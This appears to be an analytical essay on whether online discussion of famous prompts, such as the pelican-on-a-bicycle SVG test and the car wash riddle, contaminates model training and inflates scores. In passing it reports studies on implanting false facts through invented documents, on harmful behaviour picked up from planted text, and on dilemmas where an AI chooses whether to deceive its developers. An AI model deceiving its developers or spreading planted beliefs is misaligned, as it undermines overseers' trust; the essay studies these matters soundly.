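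When trained on 300 identical copies of each description, GPT-3 behaved as described at most 6% of the time. It did so 2% of the time without this training, and the researchers attributed the difference to noise. When trained on 300 different rewordings instead, it reached 17%. So the model sometimes learned to act on a description from many rewordings, but not from repeated copies. Online discussion of a famous prompt is much more like the rewordings, and removing duplicates makes it even more so, because that takes out the copies and leaves the rewordings.

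Models were worse at connecting information from two documents. For example, one document said that a company called Latent had made Pangolin, and another said that Pangolin answers in German. When acting as "Latent's AI assistant" or one of its counterparts, the best model answered correctly only 9% of the time. To learn from online discussion of the pelican prompt, a model would often have to connect the code on one site with the verdict on another.

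These models were weak by today's standards, and Berglund and colleagues found that larger ones did better. In a later study, *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), Imran, Lamb and Atkinson trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on descriptions of invented chatbots. The model could then correctly name at least one of the chatbots when shown some typical replies. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) reviews experiments in which models worked out a hidden concept from many training examples, none of which identified it alone. Song and colleagues suspect that models can combine scattered clues about benchmark questions in a similar way.

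However, GPT-3 could already write German, so it only had to learn from the description when to do so. Berglund and colleagues point out that a tougher test would use tasks the model had never seen. They also found that even small models could learn to recall a description, but acting on it was harder. Commentary should therefore help most when the model already has the necessary skill. That is probably true of the car wash for most current models, but of the pelican only for models that can draw reasonably well.

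### Would bad drawings make a model worse?

When people ask whether AI companies train on his published pelicans, Willison answers that it "would be a big mistake". His reason takes one sentence, but the full argument needs three premises:

1. A model trained on the collection learns to make drawings like the ones in it.
2. Most of those drawings are bad.
3. The model would draw better pelicans without them.

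If all three are true, training on the collection makes the model draw worse pelicans, so a good pelican is evidence that the collection had little influence.

The second premise was clearly true in November 2025, when Willison made the argument. It is weaker now that his blog also has the much better drawings of autumn 2026, although a model can only have learned from those if its training data is recent enough. Whether the third premise holds depends on the model. Training on mediocre drawings of bicycles could hold back a model that draws well, but a small model that can't draw a recognisable bicycle might improve by copying them.

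Bad drawings can be useful training data if they are labelled, because in pretraining a model learns what tends to appear in a particular context. If a drawing comes with the remark that the bicycle frame is broken, the model can learn what a broken frame looks like. Post-training can then steer it towards the kind of drawing that people praise. The pelican drawings usually come with comments and sometimes with rankings.

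Some evidence suggests that models can learn which material to trust. In another experiment by Berglund and colleagues, two invented news sources disagreed about what various chatbots did. The training data also showed which source was right about 40 of the chatbots. When one source was right 75% of the time, GPT-3 agreed with that source on 92% of the remaining chatbots. But the model only had to recall a description, not use it for anything difficult.

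Written judgments of drawings may not teach a model geometry. It can learn that people dislike broken frames without learning where the bars meet. I expect this to be a serious limit for weak models. Reinforcement learning could help stronger models get around it, because if a remark leads the model to try a new approach, that approach only has to work occasionally for training to reinforce it.

In a third experiment in *Taken out of context*, researchers trained two versions of a small model, only one of them on text saying that Pangolin speaks German. They then asked both to write film reviews as Pangolin, rewarding them with up to 1 point for a positive tone and 10 points for writing in German. The version trained on the text about Pangolin was soon answering in German 88% of the time and earned about 9 points per review. The other never learned to write in German and stayed below 1 point.

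Something similar could happen with drawings, though nobody has tested it for pelicans. A model whose training data includes many complaints about legs may be more likely to try drawing one leg behind the frame, and a judge model that scores the result higher would reinforce this. This would only happen if the developer trained the model on drawings of this kind, so any improvement would come from both the commentary and that training.

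So Willison's argument holds when a model merely imitates unlabelled drawings that are worse than its own. It doesn't rule out that reading about pelicans could help.

### Are a few threads enough to matter?

Another plausible argument against contamination is that the discussion makes up too little of the training data to have an effect. Suppose the web has 10,000 pages about the pelican test, with 1,000 tokens each, and each page appears once in Beam's training data. Those pages would make up 10 million of the 23.8 trillion tokens, or about 420 in every billion.

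However, even a tiny share of the training text can affect a model's answers. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) trained small language models from scratch and added benchmark questions with their correct answers to the training text. Some questions appeared 4 times and others up to 144 times. One model, with 774 million parameters (weights), trained on 15.5 billion tokens. It correctly answered 49% of the questions it hadn't seen, 65% of those it had seen 4 times and 96% of those it had seen 144 times. Four copies of an average question come to about 200 tokens, or 13 in every billion. That is a far smaller share than the imaginary pelican pages, yet it raised accuracy by 16 percentage points.

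More training data weakens the effect. The researchers measured training length in "Chinchillas". One Chinchilla is about 20 training tokens per parameter, the amount recommended by the designers of DeepMind's Chinchilla model. When a 124-million-parameter model trained for 15 Chinchillas, 12 copies of a question spread through the data no longer made a detectable difference.

Models also forget test questions as training continues. In one run, Bordt and colleagues put all the copies into an early stretch of training and then continued with clean text. After the model had trained on a further five times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data, even the questions with 144 copies had lost their advantage. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment and found the same pattern, except that the questions with 144 copies kept a small but statistically significant lead. The researchers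 suspect this lead came from differences between the groups of questions.

Forgetting happens in larger models too. Bordt and colleagues took a partly trained version of OLMo-7B, an earlier model from the Allen Institute with about 7 billion parameters, and trained it on four benchmarks, four times each. Its scores rose by 17 points on average. Continuing for 13% of the remaining training removed 87% of that gain, leaving about 2 points.

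This is good evidence that a single thread that appears once in the middle of pretraining has little effect on the model. The case of a famous prompt differs from those experiments in several ways, most of which make a lasting effect more likely.

People keep discussing the pelican, and developers shuffle their data, so the threads are spread throughout pretraining. Bordt and colleagues found that questions spread evenly through training left a stronger trace than those bunched at the beginning or the end, but they used only exact copies. In *Taken out of context*, rewordings worked better than copies for teaching models how to act, though nobody seems to have tested how quickly models forget reworded commentary.

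Some of the discussion may also appear late in training, when little training is left to erase its effect. The Olmo 3 team took more than a fifth of its midtraining text from the web pages with the highest quality scores, so a well-written explanation of a riddle could appear again near the end. Post-training comes even later. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 10,000 ordinary examples plus three copies of six benchmarks. It scored 10.8 points higher on those benchmarks than a version trained on 15,000 ordinary examples. A few famous prompts in a post-training set could therefore affect a model's answers more than many pages in the pretraining data.

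The effect of model size is harder to judge. When trained on the same amount of text, larger models gained more from repeated questions. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) also cites evidence that larger models pick up harmful behaviour from tiny amounts of planted text much faster than smaller ones. But the largest models also train on far more text, which helps them forget.

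We can't tell whether Beam would retain repeated text or forget most of it. Beam has 501 billion parameters but uses only about 23 billion for any one token. Its 23.8 trillion training tokens are about 2.4 Chinchillas if we count all the parameters, and about 51 if we count only those used for each token. The first figure suggests that repeated text could leave a clear trace, and the second that the model would forget most of it. We don't know which figure to use, because the models in the forgetting experiments used all their parameters for every token.

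Even heavy exposure to a test can fail to improve a model's score. The Olmo 3 team discovered that its midtraining data contained all of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Removing the problems slightly raised the model's score on them. A likely reason is that the leaked copies had a different format from the test. Commentary on a prompt is rarely formatted as a direct answer to it, so some of that commentary may never affect how a model answers.

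The "too few threads" argument is therefore stronger for the pelican than for the car wash. Thousands of people have explained in their own words that you have to drive to the car wash, and each explanation contains the complete answer. People complain about the legs and frames in pelican drawings just as often, but any one good drawing may appear only a few times in the data, so a model is much more likely to memorize the complaints than the coordinates of a good drawing.

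## How much indirect exposure raises scores

The forgetting experiments used exact copies of test questions, but people who discuss a test online mostly reword it. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* measures how often training data contains reworded test problems and how much they raise scores. It studies benchmarks whose problems all have checkable solutions, so only some of its results apply to the pelican-on-a-bicycle prompt.

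### Searching for the same problem in other words

The researchers searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and 1% of its earlier training data, about 260 gigabytes of text, for semantic duplicates of problems from four benchmarks. The benchmarks were MBPP (short Python exercises), CodeForces (programming competition problems), MuSR (long murder mysteries) and ZebraLogic (logic grid puzzles).

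The researchers narrowed the search with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity measures how alike two lists are. It is 1 for a perfect match and near 0 for texts with little in common. For each MBPP and CodeForces problem, the researchers took 100 candidates per dataset from the most similar 0.1% of texts. They used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to check whether each candidate was a duplicate, then used the stronger Gemini 3 Pro to recheck those Flash had labeled duplicates.

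A training text counted as a duplicate if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test problem. One MBPP exercise, for example, is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. Its match in the training data is to find the largest sum of any stretch of a list of numbers. The two share few words, but if you count each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1, the exercise becomes the training problem.

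By this definition, 76% of the CodeForces problems and every MBPP problem had at least one duplicate. For MBPP, 40% of the candidates sampled from the top 0.1% were duplicates, so about 4 in every 10,000 training examples duplicate any given problem (0.4 × 0.001 = 0.0004). CodeForces problems had only a few duplicates each.

It is debatable whether all of this counts as contamination. Among the confirmed CodeForces matches, 63% were different problems solved by the same algorithm, and only a quarter were paraphrases or near-verbatim copies. The method for finding the largest sum is in many textbooks, and we would give a student credit for recognising it in a new exercise. Other MBPP exercises involve calculating the volume of a sphere or finding the even numbers in a list, and any large collection of code will cover these tasks.

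The counts also depend on the judge models. When the researchers labelled 190 pairs by hand, the first judge had missed 30% of the CodeForces duplicates in which the test problem was a special case of the training problem. They call their totals lower bounds for this reason, and because they searched so little of the pretraining data. But the judge also wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of some kinds of non-duplicate. At that rate, 100 candidates would include about five false duplicates, enough to make almost any problem look contaminated if the second judge didn't remove them. The MBPP result is fairly safe, because the single closest text was already a duplicate for 90% of the exercises. For CodeForces that figure was 28%, so the 76% depends more on the judges.

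### Why the standard filters fail

The researchers then ran published filters on the confirmed duplicates. The most effective was OpenAI's method for GPT-4, which looks for matching 50-character strings. It removed only 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.3% of the MBPP ones. Olmo 3's own filter removed 5.8% and 0.1%, and all the methods together removed 10.9% and 0.6%.

The filters failed mostly because the duplicates have different wording. Earlier filtering may also explain part of the failure, because the Olmo team had already filtered the later training data, leaving duplicates that a text-matching filter tends to miss. Of nine model reports that the researchers surveyed, only Google's for Gemini 2.5 mentioned filtering by meaning, and it gave no details.

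Exact copies of test questions can also end up in training data. At least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic puzzles were in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data word for word, an error the Olmo team has since fixed.

The researchers also trained two models to recognise duplicates by meaning, and both agreed with the judge's labels at least 95% of the time. But even a perfect detector of semantic duplicates would not flag a complaint about a pelican's legs, because the complaint neither states the drawing task nor solves it.

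### Training on half a test

To find out whether duplicates raise scores, the researchers split each benchmark in half. They trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half, the "seen" problems, then tested it on the original problems from both halves. As a control, they also tested it on a different benchmark meant to need similar skills.

If only the seen half improves, the model has learned those particular problems. If the unseen half improves too, the model has learned something about that kind of problem, and the researchers call this shallow generalization if the control test does not also improve.

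Suppose the seen half rises by 15 points, the unseen half by 10 and the control test by 2. We can divide up the 15 points by subtraction:

- 15 − 10 = 5 points come from having seen those particular problems.
- 10 − 2 = 8 points are shallow generalization.
- 2 points are a broader improvement.

Shallow generalization then accounts for 8/15 of the rise, or 53%. This assumes that a one-point gain on the control test reflects the same improvement as a one-point gain on the benchmark. If the control is so hard that a better model still scores about the same, the broader improvement may be much larger than 2 points, which would make the shallow share smaller.

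The table gives some of the actual results, as changes in percentage points from Olmo 3's scores before this training.

| Training material | Seen half | Unseen half | Control test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | +21.9 | +21.3 | −0.6 |
| MuSR, same logic in a new story | +19.8 | +20.2 | +1.0 |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | +11.5 | +6.5 | −0.6 |
| ZebraLogic, paraphrases | +2.3 | −0.7 | −0.8 |
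| ZebraLogic, paraphrased with new subjects and reordered clues | −8.9 | −8.5 | +0.3 |
| MBPP, exact copies | +16.6 | +2.4 | −6.1 |
| MBPP, reworded tasks with new solutions | +8.7 | +7.2 | +11.7 |

MuSR shows the pattern most clearly. Its creators generated each mystery from a tree of facts about means, motive and opportunity, so the researchers could keep the tree and have a model write a new story around it. Training on these stories raised accuracy from 66% to about 86% on both the seen and unseen halves of the mysteries. Knowing who committed a particular murder therefore can't have contributed much, and the model had learned how to handle MuSR mysteries in general.

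Olmo 3 also trained on worked reasoning written by Claude Opus 4.5, which gets 92% on these mysteries. When the weaker GPT-4.1 mini wrote the reasoning instead, Olmo 3 reached only about 82%.

The other two benchmarks gave different results. On MBPP, training on exact copies mostly helped with the copied exercises. Training on reworded exercises with new solutions raised scores on both halves of the benchmark, but it raised scores on the control test, HumanEval, even more, so by the subtraction above none of the MBPP gain is shallow. On ZebraLogic, paraphrases had almost no effect, and combining three kinds of change made the model worse. The researchers suspect that the altered puzzles and the reasoning that went with them were too different from the real test. ZebraLogic is also a poor test of unseen problems, because Olmo 3 had already trained on about half of the puzzles.

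The researchers admit that two of their control tests were weak. For MuSR they used TrueDetective, on which Olmo 3 scored 28% when guessing would give about 24%. A real improvement might not show up on a test that hard. For ZebraLogic they used ARC-Challenge, which consists of science questions rather than logic puzzles. HumanEval was the only control that was both closely related and not too hard for the model, and the gain did transfer to it. So the evidence that duplicates raise scores is good, at least for MuSR and MBPP, but the evidence that the improvement is shallow is much weaker.

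To check whether any text on a similar topic would help, the researchers also trained Olmo 3 on the non-duplicate texts most similar to the test problems. MBPP accuracy rose from 46% to 49%, MuSR accuracy went from 66% to either 65% or 69% depending on the source of the texts, and ZebraLogic accuracy fell from 37% to 23%. The researchers conclude that similarity alone is not enough.

That is reasonable for MBPP. For MuSR, however, the closest texts had a similarity of only about 0.4, and none of them resembled a MuSR mystery. The unseen half is a better comparison. For each mystery in that half, every story in the training set was about a different crime, yet the model still improved by 20 points. Other mysteries of the same type therefore seem to help as much as duplicates do.

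### What a natural rate means

Those experiments used more concentrated exposure than ordinary post-training would. To get closer to ordinary conditions, the researchers replaced 500 of 10,000 general examples with rewritten MuSR mysteries, four for each of the 125 seen mysteries. Four rewrites per 10,000 examples is the rate they had estimated for MBPP exercises. They trained Olmo 3 and two of Alibaba's Qwen models on this mixture and compared them with versions trained on clean data.

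After ten passes through the data, the contaminated models scored 10 to 11 points higher than the clean ones on the unseen mysteries and 13 to 17 points higher on the seen ones. The result for Olmo 3 is less reliable than the other two. Halfway through training, its contaminated and clean versions were level on the unseen mysteries, and about half of the final gap arose because the clean version's score fell.

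The "natural" rate also comes from elementary programming exercises, and the researchers found no natural duplicates of MuSR. Each mystery had only four duplicates, but with 125 mysteries, one training example in twenty was a murder mystery, which gave the model a lot of practice at one kind of problem.

A viral prompt is a single item, so at the same rate it would contribute 4 examples in 10,000, not 500. The hypothetical pelican pages from the previous section made up about 420 tokens in every billion, which is roughly a thousand times rarer. Pretraining and post-training amounts are not directly comparable, but we clearly can't apply the 10 or 11 points to the pelican prompt.

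### Training on discussion instead of questions

The evidence so far involved problems with solutions, but Xu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *DCR*, came closer to testing the effect of commentary. They continued the pretraining of nine models, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, on ordinary web text mixed with about 10 million tokens of chosen material. In one condition, this material was research papers that cite a particular benchmark. In another, it was papers and background reading on the same subject that do not cite it. The difference in scores between the two conditions gives a rough idea of how much discussion of the test adds to the effect of general reading.

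Training on papers that cite a benchmark raised scores only slightly more than training on the background reading did. On LIAR2, which asks models to sort political statements into six grades of truthfulness, the citing papers raised accuracy by about 8 points on average across the nine models, and the background reading raised it by about 6. On the school maths problems of GSM8K, the average difference was less than 1 point. Training on test questions with their answers had a much larger effect. It raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on GSM8K from 60% to 77%, while training on papers citing the benchmark raised it to 64%.

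Even the 2-point gain on LIAR2 may have another cause. The background reading included general news, so it probably contained less about detecting fake news than the papers citing the benchmark, and those papers may quote some of its questions. Some of the gains also seem to come from small models learning to give a usable answer. On a test that asks whether film reviews are positive or negative, the smallest model started at 29%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Training on papers that cite the test raised its score to 42%.

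Research papers about a benchmark also reveal a smaller share of the answers than threads about a riddle do. GSM8K has more than a thousand test questions, and a paper about it will give the answers to a few at most, whereas a thread about the car wash riddle gives the answer to its single question. We can therefore infer little about riddles from the small effect in this study.

The behaviour experiment by Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) in *Alignment Pretraining* is in some ways a closer match for a riddle. They wrote thousands of multiple-choice questions in which an AI system faces a dilemma, such as whether to deceive its developers, and must choose between an acceptable action and a harmful one. For each of 2,671 questions, they generated about 2,800 documents, including news articles, lectures and stories, in which an AI in a similar situation acts well and the text explains why.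 They then pretrained a 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch with these documents added to its training data.

A model trained on documents about AIs behaving well chose the harmful action 9% of the time on questions the documents covered, compared with 45% for a model trained without them. On questions the documents didn't cover, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. Documents about AIs behaving badly had a much smaller effect, raising the rate from 45% to 51% on the questions they covered and leaving it at 40% on the others.

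So discussion in pretraining can change which of two answers a model picks, even if the discussion never shows the question in its test format. Choosing between two described actions takes little skill, as does answering "walk" or "drive". But the exposure was heavy. Each question had about 2 million tokens of documents, a share of the training text around nine times that of the imaginary pelican pages. The documents for thousands of questions all pushed the model towards the same kind of answer, and together they made up about 1% of the training text.

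The content of the discussion also matters. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes experiments in implanting false facts by training models on invented documents. Documents worked best when they stated the fact directly and agreed with one another. A realistic look mattered much less, and the apparent credibility of the people and institutions in them made little difference. These results suggest that a blunt forum comment could teach a model the answer to a riddle as well as an expert's article could. Threads that quote chatbots recommending a walk, or people defending that answer as a joke, would make the correct answer harder to learn.

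Word order could matter too. Berglund and colleagues found that training a model on a sentence that gave an invented man's name before his office did not make it more likely to produce the name when given the office. Online threads about a riddle usually give the question before the answer, so this limit should not stop a model from learning the answer from them.

### Learning from other models' failures

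Much of the commentary on a viral prompt is about failed attempts. The MBPP experiments can't show what a model learns from failures, because the duplicates came with solutions that had passed the exercises' own tests. A study of maths training provides limited evidence on this question.

In *Unleashing the Reasoning Potential of Pre-trained LLMs by Critique Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Nie and colleagues (2025) collected 100 attempts by ten models at a single maths problem and had seven stronger models criticise each attempt. After removing faulty criticisms, they kept 600 and trained other models to write them when given the problem and an attempt.

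Training a 7-billion-parameter maths model from Alibaba on criticisms of attempts at a single problem raised its average score on six other maths benchmarks from 27% to 42%. Training it instead on 600 correct solutions to the same problem lowered its score to 23%. The researchers tried four problems, and the most effective was one that the model got right about half the time. They think the even mixture of good and bad attempts made the criticisms more instructive.

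This is weaker evidence than it first appears that people's complaints about pelicans could improve a model's drawing, because the criticisms were about 600 tokens long, went through the attempt step by step, and came from models that could mostly solve the problem. Someone who posts "both legs are on the same side" identifies one real fault in seven words and leaves the reader to work out the rest.

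The gain also varied a lot between models. A small Llama model improved by only 4 points. Wang and colleagues also report a stricter measurement of the Alibaba model's starting score, which reduces its gain from 15 points to 10. They cite other work in which even random rewards improved Qwen maths models. It seems likely that the training mostly brought out an ability the models already had. Criticism might similarly help a model that can almost draw a bicycle, but probably not one that hasn't learned where the bars meet.

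### From benchmarks to a single prompt

A retelling of the car wash riddle that includes the answer is a full semantic duplicate, so findings on reworded benchmark problems apply to it fairly directly. Training on such retellings can raise a model's chance of answering the original correctly, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Training on reworded problems raised scores on the seen half by 20 points for MuSR, 9 for MBPP and hardly at all for ZebraLogic.

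The results on unseen problems are harder to apply to famous prompts. The MuSR models were trained on 125 different mysteries, so they had plenty of chances to learn what the mysteries have in common. A model trained on a thousand threads about the car wash prompt gets a thousand explanations of the same errand. It might learn a rule that helps with other errands, or only the answer to this one.

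A good SVG of a pelican on a bicycle is a duplicate of the test prompt with a solution, so training on enough of them should help. The MuSR results suggest that good drawings of other animals on other vehicles might help nearly as much, which would make it hard to distinguish training on the pelican prompt from training on that whole kind of task. The soft contamination results don't apply to comments without code. The study of maths criticisms is a closer match for those comments, but it tested written reasoning rather than the placing of shapes.

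None of these studies trained a model on public commentary about one famous prompt and then tested it on that prompt. They also don't show how many threads it would take to raise a score, whether bad drawings posted with complaints would raise or lower it, or whether any effect would last through the long reinforcement learning that current models go through.

Researchers could test this directly with an open model like Olmo 3. They could train one copy with a few thousand pelican threads added, a second with the same threads but all the SVG code removed, and a third with an equal amount of unrelated forum text. Each copy would then draw many pelicans on bicycles and flamingos on scooters, and judges would rate the drawings without knowing which copy made them. If the second copy, trained on the threads without code, drew better pelicans than the third but no better flamingos, that would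 indicate contamination through commentary. The difference in their pelican ratings would measure how much the contamination raised the second copy's score.

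## Riddles whose answers are discussed online: the car wash and letter counting

The car wash riddle is better than the pelican for studying contamination from online discussion, because we know almost to the day when people began discussing it. A model released before mid-February 2026 can't have learned the answer from that discussion.

### Four days in February

On 15 February 2026, a Mastodon user called Kévin told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car at a car wash 50 metres away and asked whether he should walk or drive. Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all told him to walk, which would leave the car at home. The post reached Hacker News and collected 1,499 points and 943 comments within ten days, according to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026).

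On 19 February Felix Wunderlich, who works with Opper, a company that sells access to many developers' models through one service, published *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*. He gave each model the question with no system prompt, and required it to choose "drive" or "walk" and fill in a field with its reasoning. On the first run 11 of the 53 chose "drive". He then asked every model ten more times. Only five were right every time: Claude Opus 4.6, Grok-4, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. GPT-5 was right seven times, and 33 models were never right.

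All five reliable models came out before the Mastodon post, so online discussion can't explain their success unless their training data included an older version of the riddle. But they may not all have solved it by reasoning. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small, cheap model, was reliable, while the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 4 of 10 runs. Flash Lite may just tend to answer "drive". Perplexity's Sonar, which searches the web, gave the right answer in the first run, on the grounds that walking burns calories, growing food takes energy, and walking 50 metres therefore pollutes more than driving. In the next ten runs it gave the same argument but answered "walk" each time.

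The survey company Rapidata also put the same two-button choice to 10,000 people for Wunderlich, and only 71.5% chose "drive". Seven of the 53 models did better. Some of the other 28.5% were probably not paying attention, but some may have thought the question odd. People who want to take their car through a car wash don't normally ask whether to walk there, so a cooperative listener may look for an unusual situation in which walking makes sense, such as the car being there already. IBM described the public reaction as split between sceptics who took the failures as proof that AI isn't intelligent and defenders who blamed an unclear question. The blogger thinkingaides replied in *The Car Wash Test* that when a speaker mentions nothing unusual, we should assume that the car is with its owner, as it ordinarily would be.

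I think the ordinary reading is clearly the right one. But the ambiguity matters for contamination, because public discussion teaches models what people mean by the question as well as how to answer it. One Hacker News user reported that Claude Sonnet 4.6 always got it right if he first told it he was testing its intelligence. A model trained on discussions of the car wash test can recognize the question as a test without that hint.

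### How far would a model walk to a car wash?

A single answer depends partly on luck, so Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, looked at the probabilities behind the answers. Before a language model picks a word, it gives every possible next word a probability. The researchers put the question to seven open models, started the answer for them with "Final:", and compared the probabilities of the two possible continuations:

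s = ln(P(walk) / P(drive))

This is called the log-odds. At 0 the two words are equally likely, and each point multiplies the odds of "walk" over "drive" by about 2.7. With the car wash 100 metres away, six of the seven models gave "walk" a higher probability than "drive" in all six phrasings. Their average scores ranged from +2.2 (9 to 1 in favour of walking) to +13.8 (about a million to 1). The seventh, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, averaged −2.4 (11 to 1 in favour of driving).

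The researchers then varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. As a control, they also varied the distance for a trip to get coffee, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. A model that took into account that the car had to be at the car wash would favour driving there at every distance.

| Model | Score for coffee at 10 m | Score for car wash at 10 m | Shortest tested distance at which it would drive to the car wash | The same for coffee |
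|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | 1 km | 10 km |
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | 200 m | 1 km |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.8 | +11.8 | 500 m | 3 km |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 2 km | 5 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | 1 km | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | 3 km | never |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 10 m | 500 m |

Every model's preference for walking fell with distance in much the same way for both errands. Mentioning the car wash lowered the whole curve by a roughly constant amount, so the need for the car had some effect, but for most models it had less effect than a short distance. The famous question alone would have made GPT-OSS-120B look like the only one of the seven models that understood, but it passed because it hardly favoured walking at any distance, even 10 metres for coffee.

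The method measures a model's first inclination, because the model has no chance to think before it answers. That may be why GPT-OSS-120B preferred "drive" in all six phrasings here but was right in only one of ten runs of Wunderlich's test. The two tests presumably used the same weights and differed only in format and wording.

### Why variants beat repeats

Asking the original question ten times shows how consistent a model is. A model that has memorised "drive" would score 10 out of 10, and so would one that always recommends driving. To distinguish either from a model that understands the errand, we have to change a detail that changes the correct answer.

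Changing the distance to 10 metres doesn't change the right answer, but it makes walking seem more reasonable and removes the familiar number. Changing the goal reveals more. Someone going to the car wash to buy a gift card can walk, so a model that still answers "drive" hasn't accounted for the reason for the trip. We can also replace the car with a dog, which can walk with me to a dog wash 50 metres away.

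Li and colleagues built 100 pairs of everyday questions on this principle and called the set CORE-100. In one version of each pair an unstated requirement rules out the tempting option. In the other, a very small edit removes the requirement, such as replacing a couch that someone has to carry with a lamp. Human raters had to agree on the right answer to both. The researchers scored each model by subtraction:

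S = p_A − p_R

Here p_A is how often the model picks the cautious option, such as driving, when the requirement applies, and p_R is how often it does so when the requirement is removed. A perfect model scores 1 − 0 = 1, while a model that always says "drive" scores 1 − 1 = 0, even though it answers correctly whenever the requirement applies.

The table shows five of the ten models tested in July 2026. The last column covers the 16 pairs most like the car wash riddle, in which an object has to be at the destination.

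| Model | Cautious option when needed (p_A) | Cautious option when not needed (p_R) | S | p_A on car-wash-like questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 | 96% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 0.83 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 | 47% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 | 28% |

Human raters scored 0.87, but this score is inflated because the researchers kept only the questions on which raters agreed. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement, so a test made only of questions like the original would have ranked it first. When tested on the pairs, it came fourth, because in 19 of the 100 scenarios it usually still applied a requirement that was no longer there.

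Those 19 scenarios fit a general habit of caution better than the idea that the model learned "drive" from the internet. Across all ten models, this error was about as common on car-wash-like questions (19%) as on the other kinds (21% to 28%), which cover things like closed shops and services that a business doesn't offer. If the viral riddle had taught models one answer, we would expect the error to be more common on questions like it.

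CORE-100 may not contain the famous car wash question. An earlier, larger set by the same researchers had a pair about washing a car and buying a gift card, but a scenario with that pair's number is listed among those that failed human checking. So the scores for similar questions show whether models can handle the problem when it isn't famous. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro can, but the average model recommended driving only 46% of the time when asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car.

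Li and colleagues did not measure contamination, though they warn that it may raise scores on the original kind of question. They also found that knowing the famous answer can cause marking errors. When they told a judge model which requirement each scenario was about, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong in the versions where that requirement no longer applied. Without the hint, it agreed with the answer key every time.

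### Models often have the knowledge and don't use it

All of these models can state that a car wash washes cars. It is unclear why they don't use that fact when answering the riddle, and the reason affects how much they would have to learn from online commentary to answer correctly.

Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, call the problem salience bias, meaning that a number such as "50 metres" leads a model to start calculating before checking whether the plan can work. They wrote 1,145 requests that are full of figures but can't be carried out, such as planning how to move water with a slotted spoon. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided this error 54.8% of the time, and eight models stayed below 30%. These rates are a poor guide to everyday use, because the researchers kept rewriting the requests until a strong model failed on them.

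Some models recognised the trap but went along with the request anyway. GLM-5.1 did this in 86% of the cases where it recognised a trap. When the researchers asked about the underlying fact in such cases without the surrounding task, the models could often supply it.

Jo found something similar with the car wash question itself, in a version where the car wash is 100 metres away. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got it wrong in all 20 attempts. But when Jo then asked how the car would get washed if its owner walked, the model corrected itself 95% of the time. The follow-up question is leading, but it contains no new facts.

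Jo then tried different instructions, with 20 attempts for each. Telling the model that the car was parked in the driveway raised its success rate to 30%. Telling it to work through the situation, then the task, then the action, then the result raised the rate to 85%, and combining the two instructions raised it to 95%. With the four steps alone, the model described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 successes and as getting the person there in the three failures.

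A follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), gave the same four-step instructions to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was right 100 times out of 100. Jo then put those instructions inside an interview-coaching app's 60-line system prompt, which also told the model to lead with specifics. Success fell to 0% with one user profile and 30% with another. One reply opened with "Short answer: Walk", worked through the four steps, stated that the car had to be there, and ended by recommending driving. Jo concluded that answering before reasoning causes the failure. This is plausible but unproven, because the long prompt differs from the short one in many other ways. The follow-up also withdraws the first paper's suggestion that its results showed the app's own prompt worked.

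The CORE-100 pairs expose a weakness in both papers. Jo only asked the original question, so we don't know whether the four steps would also have led a model to tell people to drive to buy gift cards. When Li and colleagues tried similar instructions on four models, only one of 12 combinations clearly improved the difference between the paired answers, by 4 points. Another instruction told the models to imagine that the most prominent thing in the question was missing. It made DeepSeek R1 apply requirements that weren't there 31 points more often, and its score on the original kind of question hardly changed.

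This suggests that commentary could help a model pass in two ways without teaching it anything about cars. It could lead the model to use a fact it already has, or make it treat anything that looks like a trick question as one. The first would be a real improvement, though perhaps only on this question. The second would make the model worse at ordinary questions about short trips.

### Passes within days

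Four days after Wunderlich published his results, Hacker News users were posting correct answers from models he had scored at 0 out of 10, including versions of Claude Sonnet and Haiku. New pretraining takes far longer than that, and there are several simpler explanations than the companies having patched the models.

Chance is one of them. A model that answers correctly 10% of the time has a 35% chance of scoring 0 out of 10 (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). If 20 people then try it once each, there is an 88% chance that at least one gets the right answer, and those who do are the most likely to post about it. A score of 0 out of 10 is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 26% at the usual 95% confidence level.

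Wunderlich also used the models' programming interfaces and made them fill in a form, while most users type into an app that adds its own system prompt and may let the model think first. If the form put the choice before the reasoning, it would have caused the problem that Jo describes.

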